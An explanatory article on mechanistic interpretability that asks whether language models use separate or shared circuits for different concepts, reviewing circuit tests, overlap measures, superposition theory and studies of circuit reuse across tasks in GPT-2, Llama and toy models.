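# Are Concept-Specific Circuits in Neural Networks Modular or Shared?

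## What is a circuit, and what would make one modular?

A neural network is a large web of simple arithmetic units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, and no programmer assigns any unit its job. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It can conjugate French verbs, add two-digit numbers and explain how vaccines work. Each ability might have its own part of the network, which would make the network modular, or the same parts might produce all of them. The design doesn't determine which is true, so researchers have to examine the trained network.

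The question is older than language models. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how a network can spread the representation of one concept over many units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this discussion in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal mechanisms).

### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,304 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google). A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed treating the vector at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the current contents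 of the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream is always the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, layer i changes the stream like this:

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) is the output of its MLP block. Because all these outputs are added to the same sum, a part in layer 3 can feed directly into a part in layer 20, so a circuit doesn't have to run through neighbouring layers.

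An attention head takes information from the stream at one token position and adds it to the stream at another. The heads in a layer work in parallel and independently. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. A block typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream.

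A transformer's coarse parts, called components, are its attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 components in it, and 239,616 neurons. An experiment on components treats each MLP block as one unit, although the block contains 9,216 neurons. Two tasks can therefore use the same block but almost none of the same neurons within it.

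A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons polysemantic. They argue that the unit with a single meaning is often a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, and they call this unit a feature. Others use the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things called features, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that the term still has no satisfying formal definition. For questions about sharing, the useful definition of a feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents one property of the input.

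### What makes a set of parts a circuit

Olah and colleagues introduced the circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Later work on language models mostly used components of the architecture (attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons) instead of features. In both cases, a circuit is a small set of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that together cause a behaviour.

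The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced the model's ability to choose the right name to 26 heads. Some of these detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this signal to turn attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

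Two tests support such a claim. To test sufficiency, the experimenter disables everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing each outside head's output with its average over similar sentences about other people. The full model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 points of that margin, retaining 87% of the full performance. To test necessity, the experimenter disables the circuit and checks whether the behaviour disappears. This test can make a part look unnecessary even when the model normally relies on it. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of the copying took over.

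A circuit can also seem more necessary than it is, because removing any large part of a network does harm. Li and Subramani therefore compare removing the circuit with removing a random set of parts of the same size and type. They measure necessity as how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is removed, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies strict statistical versions of these tests to six published circuits, along with a test for superfluous connections. The two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed every test. Of the four discovered in trained transformers, none matched the full model, only one (for repeating earlier text) passed the necessity test, and the name circuit failed every test. All four still differed greatly from random subnetworks. So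 it is better to think of a circuit in a trained model as a part that contributes heavily to a behavior than as a self-contained mechanism.

A perfect score on both tests would not settle whether a circuit is modular. Its parts may be necessary for addition only because they are necessary for everything the network does.

### Concepts, tasks, domains and capabilities

Experiments on whether a network separates concepts rarely measure concepts themselves. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable behind a text, where each value is an attribute that people can interpret. Its examples include tense, plurality, sentiment and topic. A task is narrower and more concrete. Shi and colleagues define it as a dataset plus a score. In one of their tasks, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and the score compares the probability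 the model gives to years after 73 with the probability it gives to earlier ones. A domain of knowledge is a subject, such as virology or arithmetic, that covers many facts and tasks. A capability is something a model can do in practice, such as finding a flaw in a program, and it may draw on several domains.

The preference is practical, because methods for finding circuits need an output to score, and usually pairs of inputs that differ slightly and have different right answers. Subject–verb agreement provides these ("the key is", "the keys are"), while plurality by itself has no right answer. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B account almost entirely for its behaviour on simple agreement tests. These are not just plurality neurons, because the circuit also covers the rest of the task, which includes picking out the subject, ignoring other nouns and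 choosing a verb form.

Comparing circuits across tasks, domains or capabilities therefore provides indirect evidence about concepts. Two tasks may use the same circuit because they involve the same concept, or merely because both end in choosing a letter from A to D.

### Representation, computation and weights

"Shared" can also mean different things. Two concepts may have the same representation (the pattern of activation that stands for them), pass through the same computation, or be stored in the same weights. They can share one of these without sharing the others.

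The name movers apply shared computation to separate representations. The model represents "Mary" and "John" with different vectors, but the same heads copy both. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 samples through the copying step of these heads, and the input name was among the five most likely outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Removing these heads to make the model forget Mary would also damage its handling of other names.

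Conversely, two tasks could share a representation but process it differently. Arora and colleagues traced how the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gets from a city to the capital of its state, and found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps such as mapping the city to the state. A question about the state's neighbours could start from the same representation of the state and then use quite different components of the model.

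In InceptionV1, some concepts have separate representations but share weights. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Later layers can still tell a car from a dog as long as the two seldom appear together, so the concepts have distinct directions. But both concepts use the weights into and out of those neurons. Disabling the neurons would therefore make cars and dogs look entangled, while removing a direction might not.

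### Two measures of modularity

Modularity is a matter of degree, and two numbers capture most of it. Jaccard overlap concerns membership. It is the number of units that two circuits have in common, divided by the number of units in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Circuit overlap runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. The specificity gap, which Li and Subramani introduced, is the accuracy that task A loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed. A large gap means that task A depends much more on its own circuit than on those of other tasks.

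Suppose a network has 1,000 units, and its circuits for addition and rhyming contain 100 units each. The numbers below are invented, and losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| | Modular result | Shared result |
|---|---|---|
| Units in both circuits | 10 | 80 |
| Jaccard overlap | 10/190 = 0.05 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| Loss on addition without the addition circuit | 60 | 60 |
| Loss on addition without the rhyming circuit | 4 | 57 |
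| **Specificity gap for addition** | **56** | **3** |
| Loss on rhyming without the rhyming circuit | 50 | 50 |
| Loss on rhyming without the addition circuit | 5 | 48 |
| **Specificity gap for rhyming** | **45** | **2** |

Removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points in both columns, so a researcher who ran only that test could not tell the two networks apart. They would also have to remove the other task's circuit.

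The two measures can disagree. If the ten common units in the modular column happened to be the ones that recognise words at all, the overlap would stay at 0.05 but the gap would fall to near zero. A gap near zero is also ambiguous, because it can occur when a circuit has no effect on anything. Li and Subramani had this problem with the neurons they identified for the Mary-and-John task, because removing them did not change accuracy on that task. The gap is therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether the circuit is necessary for its own task.

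### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 0.05 sounds like almost nothing, and in the invented network it is exactly nothing: two random sets of 100 units out of 1,000 would share about ten. The general formula comes from ecology, where Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, wanted to know when two bird species share more islands than coincidence would explain. If each set contains a fraction k of all units, a given unit falls into both with probability k², and into at least one with probability 2k − k². The expected overlap is the ratio of the two:

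k² / (2k − k²) = k / (2 − k)

At k = 10% this gives 0.053, and at k = 0.1% it gives 0.0005. Small circuits share very few neurons by chance, so even a low overlap between them can be strong evidence of sharing. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, took the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six large models and sorted the tasks into four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks from the same domain and 3.0% between tasks from different domains. Han and colleagues call the sets for different domains largely distinct, which is fair, since an overlap of 3.0% means that only about 6 in 100 neurons of one circuit also belong to the other. That is still about sixty times the 1 in 1,000 expected by chance.

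The formula should use the size of the finished circuit as its fraction, which may be much smaller than the cut-off used to select neurons. Li and Subramani select the top 10% of neurons for each example of a task, then keep only those that recur in at least half of the examples. In Gemma 2 2B, this leaves 2,242 neurons on average, about 1% of the total, which gives a chance level near 0.005. Using the 10% cut-off instead would give 0.053.

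The formula also assumes that every unit is equally likely to be in a circuit, which is sometimes badly wrong. At the same 10% cut-off, component circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain about 24 components. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods, which quickly estimate how much each unit contributed to an output. With one of these methods, more than nine in ten of the components in a circuit are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of those. Two circuits with 22 MLP blocks each must share at least 18, so their overlap is at least about 0.6 whatever the tasks are.

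The realistic maximum is also below 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different variants of the same task, using the top 5% of connections, and found average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. Li and Subramani's two attribution methods, applied to the same task in the same model, produced component circuits that overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits one of the methods produced for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. An overlap of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the circuits, the kind of unit and how much two circuits for the same task overlap.

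### Why it matters for dangerous capabilities

Developers may want to remove a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous while keeping the biology that doctors and vaccine researchers need. If the dangerous knowledge is stored in its own parts of the model, they can in principle find and delete those parts without affecting the rest. If it shares parts with ordinary biology, deleting enough to remove it will damage the ordinary biology too, and limiting the deletion to spare that biology may leave much of the dangerous knowledge in place. Li and Subramani similarly conclude that editing a whole weight matrix may change other behaviours when many tasks depend on it. They think their results bear less directly on interventions that act on single directions in the activations. It would therefore help developers to know at which level, if any, the dangerous knowledge can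 be separated from the knowledge worth keeping.

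## Why would a network use the same units for different concepts?

Two tasks may share units because both need the same operation. In GPT-2 small, for example, the same name movers copy all names. Without this reuse, the network would need separate weights to copy each of thousands of names. Unrelated features can also share units, as cat faces and car fronts do in InceptionV1. The usual explanation is superposition, where features share units because images and text contain far more useful features than a layer has dimensions.

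The reason two concepts share units matters to anyone who wants to remove one and keep the other. If several names rely on the same copier, disabling it affects all of them. Detecting cars doesn't require detecting cats, so a wider network or a more careful edit could in principle separate the two. An ablation that damages both tasks can't distinguish between these cases.

According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), machine-learning papers had mentioned neurons that fire for unrelated things since at least 2016. Researchers still lacked a network small enough to show why these neurons form.

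### A network with more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built one. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, with only m numbers, and then tries to rebuild the input:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight matrix W, written W(i), is the direction of feature i in the compressed space. ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a learned offset, the bias. Training minimises the squared error, summed over all inputs and features:

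L = Σ I(i) · (x(i) − x′(i))²

The importance I(i) determines how much an error on feature i counts. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σ I(i) · (1 − |W(i)|²)² + Σ I(j) · (W(i) · W(j))², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second measures interference, which occurs when two directions overlap, so that activating one feature looks like weakly activating the other. In this linear version, the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the interference it causes, so the network uses its m dimensions for the m most important features and drops the rest. Adding a ReLU makes interference less harmful when only one feature is active. The ReLU sets negative interference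 to zero, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference as well.

Whether features share a dimension depends on how often they are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through the case of two features and one dimension. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. If the network stores one feature and always outputs "off" for the other, its expected squared error is p. If it stores both on the same dimension, as +1 and −1, it errs only when both are on and cancel out, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

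Whether features share a dimension also depends on their importance. When Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature and the sparsity of both, trained networks either dropped the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself or made it share the dimension with the first, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features entered superposition first as sparsity rose, and the most important ones entered last. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which uses a different toy model, found that features of similar importance were more likely to share. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equal, so importance plays no role. Up to m features can then stay at right angles. Beyond that, directions must overlap, at first with some features still unrepresented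 and eventually with all of them represented.

On this theory, features that are rare and only moderately useful for prediction are the most likely to share units. Specialist knowledge would often fit that description.

### Five features in a plane

In the best-known example, a network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented the two most important at right angles and left out the others. At 80% sparsity (each feature inactive 80% of the time), it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

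Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart (cosine 0.31), and all other pairs are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). Shi and colleagues review a bound showing that no five unit vectors in a plane can have a smaller total squared overlap, so by this measure five features cannot be better separated here.

Now suppose a developer wants to erase feature A by projecting it out, which means subtracting from every activation the part that lies along A's direction. Taking one direction away from a plane leaves a line, and the four other features all end up on it:

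| Feature | Cosine with A | Position on the line | Squared length kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.31 | +0.95 | 90% |
| C | −0.81 | +0.59 | 35% |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | 35% |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 90% |

B and C now point in the same direction, so no later layer can tell them apart by direction, and a strong C is identical to a weaker B. B has kept 90% of its squared length, so the edit would seem to have had little effect on B if we measured only its length.

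### Room in high dimensions

Language models have far more dimensions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Projecting out one of them removes about 0.02% of the other's squared length, which is the square of that cosine. Projecting out 100 random directions removes about 2.4% (100/4,096), and the other features stay almost as distinct in the remaining 3,996 dimensions. A space this large also holds an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, because that number can grow exponentially with the dimension.

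The tighter limit is on how many features can be active at once. A later layer that reads one feature along its direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. With 100 others active, each contributes about 0.016 to a signal of 1. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.16. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 1.6, which is larger than the signal. This is roughly why two 2026 papers reach such different results for the width needed. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a linear readout needs a width nearly proportional to k² if it must work for every combination of k active features. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) requires only that the readout work with high probability for a given input, which takes a width roughly proportional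 to k.

### Related concepts lie closer together

All of this arithmetic assumes random directions, and related concepts don't have random directions.

Elhage and colleagues tested features that always appear together. Their networks placed these features at right angles if there was room, in similar directions if there was less, and merged them into a single direction if there was very little. In a ten-dimensional network with two groups of ten features each, features were almost perpendicular to others in their own group and overlapped mainly with those in the other group. If language models did the same, concepts that occur in the same texts would be the easiest to separate.

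Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found nearly the opposite with more realistic data. They trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions overlap, the leakage from "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when training included weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. If every word has a full-length direction, the total squared weight is about the number of words, but a solution that lets correlated words share a subspace needs only about the number of dimensions, so its penalty is smaller.

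Prieto and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to language models, because its correlations come from real text and other researchers have found similar clusters inside language models. Removing one concept can therefore substantially damage related ones. If two concepts have a cosine of 0.5, projecting one out removes 25% of the other's squared length, about a thousand times as much as if their directions were random. A developer who checked the edit only on unrelated subjects would see almost none of this damage.

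### Why neurons separate worse than directions

Switching off neurons may fail to isolate a feature even when the features' directions are nearly separate. In a layer of 4,096 neurons where each feature is a random direction, each neuron carries on average 1/4,096 of a feature's squared length, so switching off one neuron does almost nothing to any feature. To remove 90% of one feature's squared length, an experimenter would have to switch off about 44% of the neurons, even when choosing the ones that carry the most of it, and every other feature would lose about 44% of its squared length too. Projecting out the feature's direction instead would remove the whole feature and only about 0.02% of the squared length of the others.

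A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that each have their own neuron and rotate both directions by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers the original features. So a neuron that responds to unrelated things does not show that the network had too few neurons for its features.

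Real MLP neurons probably mix features less thoroughly than random directions do. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors aligning features with neurons during training. The residual stream has no such function of its own, so it has no special axes. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their network, with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature as long as features were active at least half the time. When features were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important each had their own neuron and the next three shared the other two. When features were active 4% of the time or less, every feature used a pair of neurons and no neuron represented only one feature.

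### Computing with shared neurons

A network has to compute new features as well as store them, such as "this text is in French and about music" from "French" and "music". If each pair of features had its own neuron, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network can detect pairs of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features, with its bias set so that it fires only if at least two of them are active. A later layer detects whether "French" and "music" are both active by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons also fire because of other features, but if few features are active at a time, these false alarms have little effect on the average. Each pair is therefore detected by many neurons,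 which also help detect many other pairs.

The theorem holds for sufficiently large networks, but its guarantees become useful only at sizes far beyond any real layer. Hänni and colleagues also proved that all the combinations can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights. Being able to read a combination from a trained layer therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although they can represent exponentially many. In their proof, an architecture whose weights can be set to compute any ordered list of m combinations needs roughly m·log m bits to specify the list. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m cannot exceed about n²/log n. For 4,096 neurons, that is on the order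 of a million features, constants aside. The bound applies to architectures that must be able to learn any such list, and a network built for one particular list can do better.

The evidence is mixed on whether training finds these solutions. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. An early success turned out to depend on an accidental mixing of the inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and trained with squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. It shared neurons among inputs only when the loss penalized large errors more heavily. Each input then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve inputs.

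Suppose each feature in that last network uses six randomly chosen neurons. Ablating one feature's neurons would then disable at least one neuron in about 56% of the other features. Yet the Jaccard overlap between two features would average only about 0.07, the chance level for sets this small. With random packing, then, ablation would do a little damage to many features even though their overlap is no higher than chance. An overlap far above chance needs another explanation, such as reuse or a tendency for correlated features to use the same neurons.

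### Sharing without scarcity

Adding neurons should remove superposition, but it may not remove all sharing. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same work, explains how. Weights start out random, so each feature happens to correlate slightly more with one neuron than with the others. If training also favours sparse activations (in this toy model through a penalty on their total size), that neuron tends to become the only one representing the feature. When two features start out most correlated with the same neuron, it can end up representing both.

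As in the birthday problem, collisions are common even when neurons far outnumber features. With n features and m neurons, each pair of features has a 1/m chance of sharing a neuron, which gives about n²/2m collisions. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about eight. In about half the collisions, the two features have weights of opposite sign, so the output ReLU can separate them and the sharing persists. The experiments confirmed the predicted trend. Preventing collisions by adding neurons would take roughly n² neurons.

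One commenter objected that the toy data never contained two features at once, so sharing units had no downside for the network, and predicted that most of the sharing would disappear if features occurred together often enough. The researchers agreed that this needed testing but replied that most pairs of unrelated features seldom occur together in practice. The objection does limit the result to such pairs, but those are the pairs for which sharing would be most surprising.

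### The pressure towards separate units

Training also pushes apart features that interfere with each other. To reduce the interference term in the loss above, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of W(j) from W(i), and this multiple grows with the two features' overlap and importance. The effect is weaker when the features are active less often, because interference between two features that are almost always off adds very little to the loss.

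The collision experiments show the same force at the level of neurons. If two features have weights of the same sign on a shared neuron, activating one produces a false signal for the other. Training then pushes both weights to shrink, and the smaller one usually falls to zero, so its feature no longer uses the neuron. Similarly, when Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features more frequent, the other four moved away from it.

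Sharing can also make a network less accurate. Shi and colleagues describe work by Kong and others, who split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On tasks made of logical rules, the split networks were less polysemantic and more accurate, with the largest gains where each neuron had served the most features. So at least in small networks, some of the sharing reflects how the weights are arranged, and spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons can reduce it.

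These forces suggest that a trained network should contain both dedicated and shared units. Features that are frequent, important and often active together with others are the most likely to get their own neurons or dimensions, unless they are so correlated that overlap helps. Rare features that are seldom active together can share units with little interference.

### How much superposition do language models have?

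Liu, Liu and Gore made the broadest measurement in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which covers four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They examined each model's output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 50,000 rows in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. From the lengths and overlaps of the rows, they concluded that the models are in strong superposition, meaning that they represent essentially all the tokens, with overlaps, rather than only the frequent ones. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. Their toy model predicts that the part of the prediction error that depends on width should also fall as 1/m, which is an exponent of 1. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

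This is good evidence of superposition at the output of real models, but weaker evidence of how concepts are arranged inside them. Rows that outnumber dimensions have to overlap, and random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and did not measure the middle layers, where a concept such as "virus" would have to be separated from its neighbours.

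Evidence from inside the models depends more on the method. Adler and Shavit cite work by Anthropic researchers, who extracted roughly twelve million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into features. If the extracted features are the model's own, it has far more features than dimensions. An older review, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), reports experiments in which early layers held many features in superposition, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to particular features.

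Counts of polysemantic neurons are even weaker evidence. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each of two classes of film review, and found that the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. But the model processes much the same language in both classes, and even two random sets of that size would share many neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a more general problem. Standard measures count a neuron as polysemantic if it responds to both "financial bank" and "river bank", but the neuron may be processing the word "bank" before the model has worked out which meaning applies, which would be closer to reuse than to superposition. When the study separated the two effects, shared word forms explained most of the measured polysemanticity, and superposition explained only the small remainder.

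Both results can be true, since a model can hold many features in superposition while most of the overlap researchers notice in its neurons has another cause. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from lack of space, rotated directions or accidents of training.

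## Do related tasks reuse the same circuit?

If networks share units because several tasks need the same operation, the sharing should be easiest to find between similar tasks. Researchers who compare circuits for such tasks do find reuse, but how much they find depends on the model, the kind of unit, and whether they compare the circuits' parts or what the circuits can do.

### Names and colours

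*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. The first is the Mary-and-John task (indirect object identification). The second is Colored Objects, in which each prompt gives a solved example, then describes three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The two tasks share little vocabulary or grammar, but both require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

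Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find each circuit. They ran the model on two versions of a prompt with different right answers, swapped one attention head's output between the runs, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They first found the heads that act directly on the output, then the heads that influence those, and so on backwards through the model. They patched only attention heads, so the comparison leaves out the MLP blocks.

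The name circuit has the same steps as in GPT-2 small, with inhibition heads turning the movers away from the repeated name. The colour circuit also begins with heads that detect a repeated word, here the "pencil" in the question, and ends with movers. Only the middle step differs. In the colour circuit, heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers pass on which object the question is about, which steers the movers towards its colour.

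Together, the two circuits contained 32 different heads, and 25 of these were in both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. Two random sets of heads of the same size would overlap by about 0.04. Circuits for two less similar tasks had only 17% to 25% of their components in common with the name and colour circuits, so not every pair of tasks shares this much. The three inhibition heads and a negative mover, a head that lowers the score of whatever word it attends to, were only in the name circuit, while the three content gatherers were only in the colour circuit.

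GPT-2 Medium gets the name task right every time but the colour task only 49.6% of the time, although it always answers with one of the three colours on the table. On colour prompts, the inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This intervention in effect identified the wrong colours for the model, so the mover heads' response is better evidence of reuse than the accuracy gain. The researchers did not alter the mover heads directly, but these heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. They respond to inhibition this way in the name task, so the link between the two groups of heads works for colours as well as names.

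The reuse was harder to see in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output for each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Four of XL's ten heads for the name task still behaved as movers on the colour task, but they were not among the ten strongest there. Merullo and colleagues suggest that two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads in a larger model because it has more paths through it. Ten heads are only a small part of a circuit, but the result is a reason not to expect 78% overlap in a model hundreds of times the size.

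### Counting in digits, words and months

Digits, number words and months are different sequences with the same kind of order. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, tested whether GPT-2 small uses the same components to continue all three. A typical prompt listed people born in February, March and April, and stopped where "May" should come next. The digit and number-word prompts used the same templates. They removed components one at a time, and kept a component in the circuit only if removing it would have lowered performance below 80% of the full model's.

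Four heads mattered for all three kinds of sequence. The table gives the percentage of performance that each circuit lost without them.

| Head removed | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (layer 0, head 1) | 44 | 79 | 52 |
| 4.4 | 33 | 34 | 73 |
| 7.11 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 9.1 | 35 | 28 | 43 |

Lan and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses three of these heads. Head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence. In a prompt with months in order and digits out of order, it linked the months to each other but did not link the digits. Head 7.11 passes this information to the end of the prompt, and head 9.1 attends to the latest member and makes the model more likely to predict the next one. The MLP block in layer 9 probably contributes most to finding the successor, since the right answer usually appeared in the model's intermediate predictions only after that block.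 Removing the block reduced performance by more than 90%.

Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model from Meta. When they removed the heads of each sequence circuit, the model failed on 92% to 100% of two-digit addition and subtraction problems. When they removed random components instead, it failed on 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions. They conclude that counting and arithmetic share circuits. The comparison with random components shows that the damage came from these particular heads, but it doesn't show that the heads specialise in numbers, because they might matter for almost everything the model does.

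A model can also use the same heads for a task when the wording changes completely. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) started with artificial prompts for Pythia-410M, a small open model. The prompts contained long runs of B and C in varying proportions. Li and colleagues picked eight heads that carried the effect of these proportions on a yes-or-no answer. They then gave the model sixteen short reports in English, such as "the item is open", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

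But just rearranging the symbols could change which heads mattered. Li and colleagues took eight heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols and changed their outputs on a different ordering. They tested whether this would have the same effect as changing the proportion. In the best case it reproduced most of the effect, with a score of 0.89 out of 1. In the worst case the score was −0.84, meaning the result was further from the target than with no intervention. Two versions of what looks like the same task can therefore have less in common inside a model than two tasks that look different.

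### Combining circuits for string edits

It is hard to say exactly which operations two tasks in ordinary language share, so Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer, with 58 million parameters, on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "repeat" returns it twice, "reverse" returns it backwards, and "echo" returns it with the last symbol doubled. For each operation, they learned a mask that keeps as few of the model's activations as possible and replaces the rest with their averages, while preserving the operation's output.

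The copy circuit was the smallest, and the other circuits contained most of it. The repeat circuit could also copy, with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not do the other tasks. One would expect this if the larger circuits contained a copying routine plus something else.

Overlap alone is a poor guide to whether one circuit can do another's task. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, but these circuits are large. The largest keeps 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.24. The circuits for reverse, swap (which exchanges the first and last symbols) and shift (which moves the first symbol to the end) overlapped more, by 0.36 to 0.42, but did worse on other tasks than most circuits. For example, the swap circuit reversed only 27% of strings correctly.

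Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo alone, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. This makes some sense, because echo starts like repeat and then needs the symbol that reverse would produce first. Merging the swap and reverse circuits gave 33% accuracy on shift, which neither could perform alone.

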